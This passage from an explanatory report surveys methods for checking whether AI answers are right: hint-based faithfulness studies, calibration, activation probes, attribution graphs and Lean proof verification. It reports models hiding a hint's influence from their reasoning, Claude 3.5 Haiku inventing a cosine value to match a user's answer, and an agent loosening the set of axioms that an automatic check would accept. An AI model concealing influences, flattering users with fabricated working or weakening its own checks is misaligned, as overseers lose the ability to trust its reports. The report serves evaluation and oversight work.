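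In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that gave the professor's opinion (53.9%). These rates also depend on how acknowledgements are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

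Which text the evaluator can read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

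Users of many commercial models see only the final answer, so they would miss more than half of these influences. The figures are rough because words such as "pattern" and "source" counted as acknowledgements wherever they appeared, and some models may have chosen the same wrong option without the hint.

A hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if that reasoning never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to examine one option more closely and find a real argument for it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) therefore warn in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out the hint does not by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A model may also ignore the hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their right answer despite a misleading hint in 67%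 to 76% of cases, and many did not mention the hint. This omission matters less because the hint had no visible effect on the answer.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies. It accepted that people cannot take everything in a trace at face value, but asked whether traces contain enough information to monitor models in practice. A model can copy "the answer is C" without working anything out, so METR also used clues that take reasoning to exploit. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that use. METR suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps with long tasks, instead of as the model's account of itself.

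The two sets of results are compatible. A model that has to write down intermediate results to solve a problem will leave them in the trace, but a nudge towards one option requires no working and may not appear there. The lawyer can therefore expect to find a long damages calculation in the trace, but she can't rely on it to show that her own opinion swayed the model. METR's result is about detecting that a model used a clue, which a monitor could do without judging whether the reasoning was sound.

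Hint tests may also become less informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than its earlier models. That is good for reliability, but it leaves fewer cases for checking whether the model admits that a hint influenced its answer.

### How well the tests detect unfaithful reasoning

To measure how well a faithfulness test works, researchers need reasoning traces whose faithfulness they already know. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides traces that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The traces come from four models answering questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analyses 1,303 of them.

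| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 682 | 107 |
| **Wrong answer** | 281 | 233 |

One standard measure deletes each reasoning step in turn and averages how much the probability of the model's answer changes. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. A useful measure would score a faithful trace above an unfaithful one well over half the time. On 633 traces from two open models, this measure did so only 35% of the time, and 33% among traces with right answers, so it tended to score unfaithful traces higher.

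Angdembay and colleagues suggest this is because a model that really solved the problem can fill in a deleted step, whereas one that wrote a justification for an answer it could not derive depends on the text. Deleting a step would therefore change less in the first case. To test this, they added a hint towards the right answer to mathematics questions that two models had got wrong. They then compared traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint with traces in which it had solved the problem unaided. The measure ranked the pairs correctly only 39% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

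The best detector was an ordinary language model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the question and the trace, but not the reference answer, and rated how unfaithful the trace seemed. It rated unfaithful traces as more suspicious than faithful ones 78% of the time overall, 83% among right answers and 68% among wrong ones. None of the measures based on deleting steps, checking whether each step follows, or mapping how steps connect did detectably better than chance on wrong answers. An evaluator without ground truth does not know which answers are wrong, so the detector's overall score could hide its weakness on them.

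Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found a similar reversal in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They gave two models science questions with hints and looked at the answers that the hint had changed. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. A measure of how much the answer changes when the model cannot use its reasoning nevertheless ranked DeepSeek-R1 as more faithful. Measures based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning ranked Qwen3-8B higher, in line with how often each model acknowledged the hint. The comparison covers only two models and treats mentioning the hint as the standard of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

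According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided human labels by building tasks in which the model's output shows which intermediate computations must have happened. Angdembay and colleagues report that measures based on altering the reasoning scored below chance on these tasks too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that labels obtained this way are tied to particular tasks, and that training a model to improve on one faithfulness measure may not improve it on others. An evaluator should therefore name the test and its result instead of just calling a trace "faithful".

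### What a faithfulness test adds to an estimate

Among the human-labelled traces, 71% of those labelled faithful had right answers, compared with 31% of those labelled unfaithful. A label would therefore be useful evidence about whether an answer is right. But Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see whether each answer was right, which may have influenced their labels. The GPT-4o-mini judge could not see this, yet it rated wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones 68% of the time. Some of the judge's success may therefore come from recognising wrong answers.

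In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured faithfulness without human labels and found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. They had a language model identify which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measured how much the model's predictions also depended on other earlier steps. They treated a trace as less faithful when these other steps accounted for a larger share of the dependence. When they told a model that an expert endorsed its answer and instructed it not to mention this, the measure responded as expected. On MATH, the other steps' share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%.

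The table shows how often a wrong answer from Qwen3-30B scored as less faithful than a right one. The percentages are calculated from the effect sizes that Liu and colleagues report, and 50% would mean no link between faithfulness and correctness.

| Questions | Whole trace | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59% | 44% |
| Omni-MATH-2, harder mathematics | 57% | 44% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, combining several facts | 41% | 63% |

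The score for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer (rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and tests). An evaluator who can measure this score can also measure the model's uncertainty directly, which is simpler.

On this evidence, a result from one of these tests should hardly change an evaluator's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right, unless a calibration set shows that the result predicts errors on similar questions. The result can still help the evaluator decide which other evidence to discount. If the lawyer asks again in a new conversation without giving her opinion and the model calls the clause unenforceable, its earlier agreement with her was not an independent judgement. If it gives the same answer as before several times without hearing her opinion, she has ruled out that opinion as a source of error.

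Faithfulness tests can be used more directly to predict what a model will do next. Pres and colleagues describe a test that changes a factor that the model called decisive in its trace and checks whether the answer changes as the trace implies. If the model gave a missing signature as the reason a contract is invalid, a lawyer can add the signature and ask again. She can also change a detail that the model treated as irrelevant, such as the company's name. If the stated reasons correctly predict the answers to many such variants, she has grounds for using them to predict the next one. The predicted answer may still be wrong, since a pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits and explains the method honestly would pass this test every time.

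## Reading confidence and internal signals

Some signals may predict whether an answer is right without anyone judging the argument for it. The simplest is the model's stated confidence. This is unreliable because models often state high confidence in wrong answers, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes.

Another signal comes from the probabilities a model uses to choose its words. At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces it chose gives the likelihood of the whole answer. That likelihood also depends on phrasing, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" get different values. The evaluator can partly avoid this problem by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true, and checking the probability of the word "True".

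### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

| Answers | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Six right answers | 60% each | 99% each |
| Four wrong answers | 60% each | 90% each |

Method A's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help readers decide which answers to trust. Method B gives every correct answer a higher score than any wrong one, although the wrong answers also score close to certainty.

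To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers with similar scores and average the gap between each group's score and the share of its answers that were right. This calibration error is 0 for A and 36.6 percentage points for B. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for A, the same as guessing, and 100% for B. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and is 0.24 for A and 0.32 for B (lower is better). B is still easier to repair, because a calibration set would show that its answers scored 99% are right and those scored 90% are wrong. Relabelling A's scores would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

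A method can do well on both calibration error and AUROC while ignoring the answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. They gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance of getting that question right. The calibration error was about 1 point and the AUROC was 83%, although right and wrong answers to the same question had identical scores.

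In tests of ten confidence-scoring methods on 11 models, most methods gave steady scores when only the prompt's wording changed, but did poorly at giving different scores to answers with different meanings. An evaluator can check for this second problem without knowing the right answer, by scoring two incompatible answers to the same question. If both get 85%, at least one score is much too high.

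### Length and wording

Uncertainty may also show in how a model writes. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a pupil's idea or asking for reasons. The models wrote a short explanation for each label. A classifier then predicted whether the label matched the experts', using only which words the explanation contained. It was right 81% of the time on explanations it had not been trained on. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 54% of the time, a figure calculated from the paper's other results.

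Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer than explanations of right ones and contained more hedges, such as "might" and "could". They also contained fewer causal words, such as "because", though these were rare in both (0.12 per 100 words for wrong labels and 0.18 for right ones).

It is less clear that the classifier detected uncertainty. In the paper's example of hedging, a wrong explanation describes a teacher clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because an object is floating. The word "might" refers to the measurement and does not express the model's doubt. The classifier may also have learned which labels tend to be wrong. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each label, scores (out of a perfect 1) ranged from 0.86 for asking pupils to be accurate to 0.46 for getting them to respond to each other's ideas. Errors by Claude Sonnet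 4.5 were the hardest to detect, and the researchers suggest that detection may get harder as models write more fluently.

These were brief justifications of a label. In long reasoning traces, a shorter trace can instead be a sign of failure. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports two mathematics problems on which failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

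### Training a probe

A probe looks for signs of a wrong answer in the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text. Training one takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer questions with known answers, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at a fixed point, such as the last layer of the network at the end of the answer. Each answer is now a list of numbers, often thousands of them, with a label.
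3. Fit a classifier that turns the numbers into a probability of being right. The simplest kind uses a weighted sum.
4. Test it on new questions, including some from other sources.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on three models worked best near the middle of the network, and that a more flexible classifier beat every weighted sum tested. Probing requires access to the network's activations, so an outside evaluator cannot probe a closed model without its developer's help.

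Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models, which often reach several provisional answers before the final one. They split each reasoning trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check each provisional answer against the correct one, and recorded the model's activations at the end of each piece. The table shows the probes' AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter model, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets.

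| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K (primary-school maths) | Tested on MATH (competition maths) | Tested on AIME (harder competition maths) | Tested on KnowLogic (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% (5) | 80% (8) | 69% (25) | 56% (10) |
| MATH | 83% (4) | 84% (3) | 76% (28) | 63% (8) |
| KnowLogic | 77% (17) | 74% (19) | 81% (31) | 67% (7) |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did worse on logic. The probe trained on logic ranked AIME answers about as well as one trained on AIME, which scored 80%, but the logic probe's probabilities were off by 31 points on average. An evaluator could use it to decide which AIME answers to check first, but could not take a score of 90% to mean a 90% chance of being right.

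The probes also detected information that the models were not fully using. Stopping a model once the probe assigned high confidence to a provisional answer reduced the text it generated by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. But using confidence does not improve every method, as the failure of confidence-weighted voting showed.

A newer study, *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026), found weaker transfer. It used probes to predict answer errors from Gemma-3-4B's activations just before the model began to answer. When a probe trained on one collection of medical questions was tested on others, its AUROC fell from 62.4% to 55.8%. For questions about a given passage, the drop was from 75.9% to 70.9%. Probes trained on one of these two tasks did no better than guessing on the other. Training on several collections and keeping only 250 of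 the 2,560 activations raised AUROC on a new collection to 68.9% for medicine and 80.7% for passages. An evaluator should therefore train a probe on several sources that resemble the target questions, and still expect many errors.

Reported scores also need to be compared with a baseline. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores between 0.121 and 0.157 for probes on Qwen3 models and calls the probes reasonably calibrated. But if a model is right 86% of the time, assigning 86% confidence to every answer scores 0.12 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

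### Checking the computation behind a step

A probe can flag an error without showing what went wrong in the computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to find out with a method from Meta called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification. It works as follows:

1. Replace one component in each layer of the network with a transcoder, a substitute trained to give the same output using only a few active features at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication.
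2. For each written step, trace which words and features influenced the output, and how strongly. The result is an attribution graph, a map of these influences.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, including how many features were active, how strong they were, how densely they were connected and how certain the model was of its next word.
4. Train a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using these numbers.

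Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with true-or-false logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K word problems. A program labelled the steps in the first two tasks. A larger Llama model labelled the steps in the word problems, and people reviewed a substantial share of its labels. The table gives the AUROC for spotting incorrect steps.

| Tested on | Best simpler signal | Trained on the same task | Trained on another task | Trained on all three |
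|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% | 45.8% and 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 55.1% and 69.6% | 90.5% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 44.4% and 57.0% | 70.6% |

The simpler signals included token probabilities and two ordinary probes, which scored 53% to 56%. The new method beat them all when it was trained and tested on the same task. When it was trained on a different task, it did worse than the best simpler signal in five of six cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns. Training on all three tasks mostly solved the problem, but an evaluator facing a new kind of question may have no examples of errors on such questions to train on.

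Even on familiar tasks, the method raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of incorrect steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. It also takes too much time and computing power for routine use, and the researchers present it as a tool for studying errors.

In one case, the researchers used the classifier and graph to correct an error in the model's evaluation of 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature helped cause the error, though only in that example.

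### Attribution graphs as case studies

Researchers can also study an attribution graph by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one of their cases, the sum 36 + 59 described earlier, the model's account of its method did not match its computation.

In another case, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. The graph showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader might find the invented figure plausible. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written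 reasoning changed to reach it. With a square root that the model could calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Graphs can also support a model's stated reasons. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, the model proposed asking about visual disturbances, explaining that they are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the word had appeared. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead proposed asking about appetite, a question that fits gallbladder disease. The diagnosis influenced the answer, but the graph cannot show that the diagnosis was correct.

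Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a particular example but not how often it does. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The graphs describe a simplified replacement for the model, so experiments on the original model are essential. Finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, since the method can miss parts of the computation. In the cosine case, it did not reveal why the model attended to the user's suggestion. The researchers also suspected beforehand what they would find, whereas an evaluator with an unfamiliar answer may not know where to look.

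### What the signals may be tracking

Anyone who trains a classifier of this kind needs questions with known answers. The classifier may learn to recognise easy questions, familiar subjects or popular beliefs, because these tend to occur with right answers in the training data.

Suppose a model gets an easy question right in nine of ten attempts and a hard one right in one of ten. A method that assigns 90% confidence to every attempt at the easy question and 10% to every attempt at the hard one is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC across all 20 attempts is 90%. But its AUROC among attempts at the same question is 50%, because they all have the same score.

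Bulut found this pattern in a real probe. The probe read a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's activations after the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of each attempt at a set of competition problems. Its AUROC was 84.9% across problems but 49.6% between attempts at the same problem. Training a probe to compare attempts at the same problem raised the second figure to at most 55.6%, and most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems. In a separate analysis of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each attempt by how often the model's other attempts at the problem were right. These scores had an AUROC of 87.3%, which is within the range that papers on probes report, even though they didn't use the reasoning.

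Difficulty is still useful evidence, because the answer to a hard question is less likely to be right. But it cannot help the evaluator choose between two conflicting answers to the same question. An evaluator who has already lowered the estimate because the model does badly on similar questions would also count much of the same evidence twice by lowering it again for difficulty.

*No Answer Needed* (2025) used a probe to predict whether models would answer trivia questions correctly, based on their activations after reading each question but before answering. A classifier given only a numerical summary of each question's text did slightly better on trivia but lost more accuracy on other subjects, so the probe had found something more general than wording or topic. But because the probe used only activations from before the answer, it could not distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one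 at the same question.

A model's activations may also contain information that other models lack. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether each of three models would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, another model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong. On factual questions that only one of two models got right, the model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage, but they had no such advantage in mathematics.

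Zhang and colleagues' probes read activations after the model reaches a provisional answer, so Bulut's result for the first few tokens does not refute their findings. Bulut predicts that the probes' scores will also shrink once somebody compares attempts at the same problem.

Even a probe that transfers to a new subject may be detecting the model's opinion of its own answer rather than whether the answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this by having four models answer questions about mathematics and film casts, then judge whether their answers were correct. Lu compared right answers that a model had confidently rejected with wrong answers that it had confidently endorsed. A simple probe trained to separate right from wrong answers in one subject, then tested on the other, ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher 57% to 87% of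 the time. Lu selected these cases because correctness and opinion conflicted, so they do not show how often a probe would fail in ordinary use. But an evaluator most needs to catch confident mistakes, and on these a probe of this kind would add little to asking the model whether its answer is correct.

Familiarity can mislead in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and that features for familiar names suppress those features. When asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer. When the researchers switched on features associated with known answers, it named a sport, apparently at random.

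Popular belief is harder to rule out, because people also write the answer keys for the transfer tests. If the experts who wrote a calibration set share a mistake, a probe that tracks their opinion will score better on it than one that tracks the truth. The evaluator can reduce this risk by including questions where later evidence overturned the accepted answer, with several right and wrong attempts at each. If a probe still ranks the right attempts higher, it is tracking more than difficulty or popular belief, at least on those questions.

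## Turning parts of the reasoning into things that can be checked

An evaluator can sometimes pick out the checkable parts of the argument for an answer, check them, and write down what must still be taken on trust. This can settle parts of the argument, which probes and confidence scores do not do. For example, nobody can test today whether a bridge will last another 40 years, but an engineer can redo the arithmetic behind the forecast, look up the traffic counts it relies on, and test a sample of the steel.

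The table lists five ways to check part of an argument, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what the evaluator intended |
| Recomputation by code | The calculation gives the stated result | Whether it was the right calculation |
| Substitution into the original conditions | The answer meets those conditions | Whether another answer meets them too, or meets them better |
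| Looking up cited facts | The source contains the claim | Whether the source is right and applies to this case |
| Experiments on sub-claims | The claim held in the cases tried | Whether it holds in other cases |

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, and its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can use. Formal proofs used to take a lot of human labor. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, an Anthropic project produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

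Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, so the type determines what counts as a proof. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair and swaps its two members.

People and models usually write short commands called tactics, and Lean builds these objects from them, instead of writing the objects directly. A small program called the kernel then checks that each object has the right type. A faulty tactic does little harm because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the tactic builds.

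If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms used. The evaluator doesn't have to find the proof persuasive or even understand it. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, describes three ways a formal proof can still fail: the statement may not be the intended one, the code may have bypassed the kernel, or the kernel or other software may have a defect.

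### Proving the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example of a mis-stated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but this Lean version covers all natural numbers a, b, c and n:

If n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, and the failed attempts would probably expose the mistake.

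A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator wants proof that a pension fund's reserves minus its payouts will never fall below zero. If the formal statement uses natural numbers, Lean rounds any negative result up to zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The theorem then holds for every fund, including one that owes more than it has.

Mistakes of both kinds turn up in the problem collections that researchers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections containing 10,318 statements, counting different versions separately. The checks found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as a counterexample or a set of premises that contradict each other. Half of these were improper axioms or placeholders in a single collection. In another collection, one problem required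 that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. Under the Lean definition, 0 is always a period, so nothing could meet the requirement and the theorem was true whatever it concluded.

An AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version of Paul Erdős's problem 124 than he had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the mistake in the problem's statement until the system found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a hard theorem is therefore a good reason to reread the theorem's statement.

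Rereading can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the classification false, but not against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

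Assumptions can also enter through the theorem's wording. Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, so an evaluator would notice a proof that declared its conclusion as an axiom. But if the theorem has the form "if H, then T" and nobody has proved H, H will not appear in the list. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalised a result about quantum computing. At one point, the researchers turned an unproved premise into an explicit assumption of this kind, which only their other checks and mathematical review could catch. Another time, an agent relaxed the list of axioms that the automatic check would accept, and an audit found the change 14 minutes later.

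### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released the solutions in October 2026 as 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three of them, which all failed because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

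About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence that the code kept errors out of the manuscripts that had it, because the three shared a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would reject a formal proof containing a false step.

That confidence extends only to what the code proves. Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but an evaluator who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that a computer had checked the proof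 of the conjecture.

### What people checked in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them have real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. No paper explained the argument, so reviewers could not start by reading one as usual. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

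The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had checked it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in the journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The proof therefore had to establish the statement as other people had defined it.

To confirm that it did, the reviewers used a tool called Comparator. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean software, the user supplies one file with the trusted statement, another with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms. A second, independently written tool confirmed the match. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be designed to mislead, and puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

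Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists further checks:

- All 175,187 modules compiled without errors.
- The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function.
- Lean's kernel rechecked every module and rejected none.
- Three other checkers, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, also accepted the proof. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default time limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

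Nanoda and con-leche read an exported copy of the proof that contained only data, so no malicious code in the original files could have interfered with them.

Using several checkers protects against a bug in one of them. Such bugs had become a practical concern by 2026, because AI models had become good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls people worrying that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

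Breitner created con-leche in response to these bugs. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote it under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent and does not cover bugs in the software that runs con-leche. Breitner therefore also made a version in another language, Rust, and this version is unlikely to have the same bugs. An evaluator who is uneasy about an AI-written checker can still use the results from nanoda and lean4lean.

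One critic, Nielsen, argued that the proof was empty because a condition in the middle of it, supposedly about geometry, was defined as "True", so everything satisfied it. Schiller traced all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the proof depends on and confirmed that the condition was trivial. But he pointed out that a trivial part does not weaken a valid proof. If a certificate contains the two facts "True" and "5 = 2 + 3", the first does not stop anyone from using the second. He found that the proof passes the geometric condition along, but he detected no step that uses its contents to draw a conclusion.

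A strange definition matters much more in the statement of a theorem, where it can change what the theorem means, than in the middle of the proof, where the kernel still checks that everything built on it follows.

### When the explanation and the formal proof differ

A formal proof can establish a theorem even when the written explanation that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are non-negative. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), to write a valid Lean proof. The written argument is still a flawed-but-correct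 solution, even though the Lean check succeeded.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. In another case, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

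An evaluator who only wants to know if the theorem is true can rely on the formal proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate needs to check it separately, because the Lean code proves only the weaker version.

### Code, substitution, sources and experiments

Most questions never receive a formal proof, but an evaluator can often recompute the numbers. A calculator would have exposed the cosine value of 0.8 that Claude 3.5 Haiku invented to match a user's answer. But recomputing the numbers does not test the choice of formula. A program that used the wrong formula for the heptagon's angles would confirm the wrong result of 252 degrees. Writing the program from the original question is safer than writing it from the model's reasoning.

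The same limit applies to formal proofs about the world. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested how well two checking procedures caught errors that researchers had planted in proofs about a game. One procedure used a Python program, and the other used Lean with a separate audit of the theorem statements. Both rejected all 12 invalid proofs. Only the Lean procedure caught the three reversed inequalities and the three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions of the game, and its audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never apply. Neither procedure detected changes to the rules of the game, because the proofs were still valid under the wrong rules.

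Substitution checks the answer directly instead of the reasoning. If a model proposes a hospital rota, a manager can check that every shift has a nurse and that nobody works two nights in a row. This can be as conclusive as a proof if any rota that meets the conditions will do. But if the model claims to have found the cheapest rota, the manager has confirmed only that it meets the conditions. The thallium solution described earlier had the same weakness, because the model never ruled out the other compounds.

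After confirming that a cited source exists, the evaluator should find the relevant passage, check that it supports the claim (some citations in the First Proof solutions did not), and see whether later work has corrected it.

Experiments usually come last because they cover only the cases tried. If a model recommends a new database design because it will make searches faster, a team can time a few thousand typical searches. A clear slowdown would refute the claim for those searches. A speed-up would support it, but the design might still fail with ten times as many users.

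### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

Some systems are designed to give reasoning in ordinary language some of the rigour of formal proof. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes one that translates each step of a reasoning trace into a logical formula, then uses a program called Z3 to check whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. Such a program can check this by looking for a way to make the earlier formulas true and the new one false. If there is none, the step follows.

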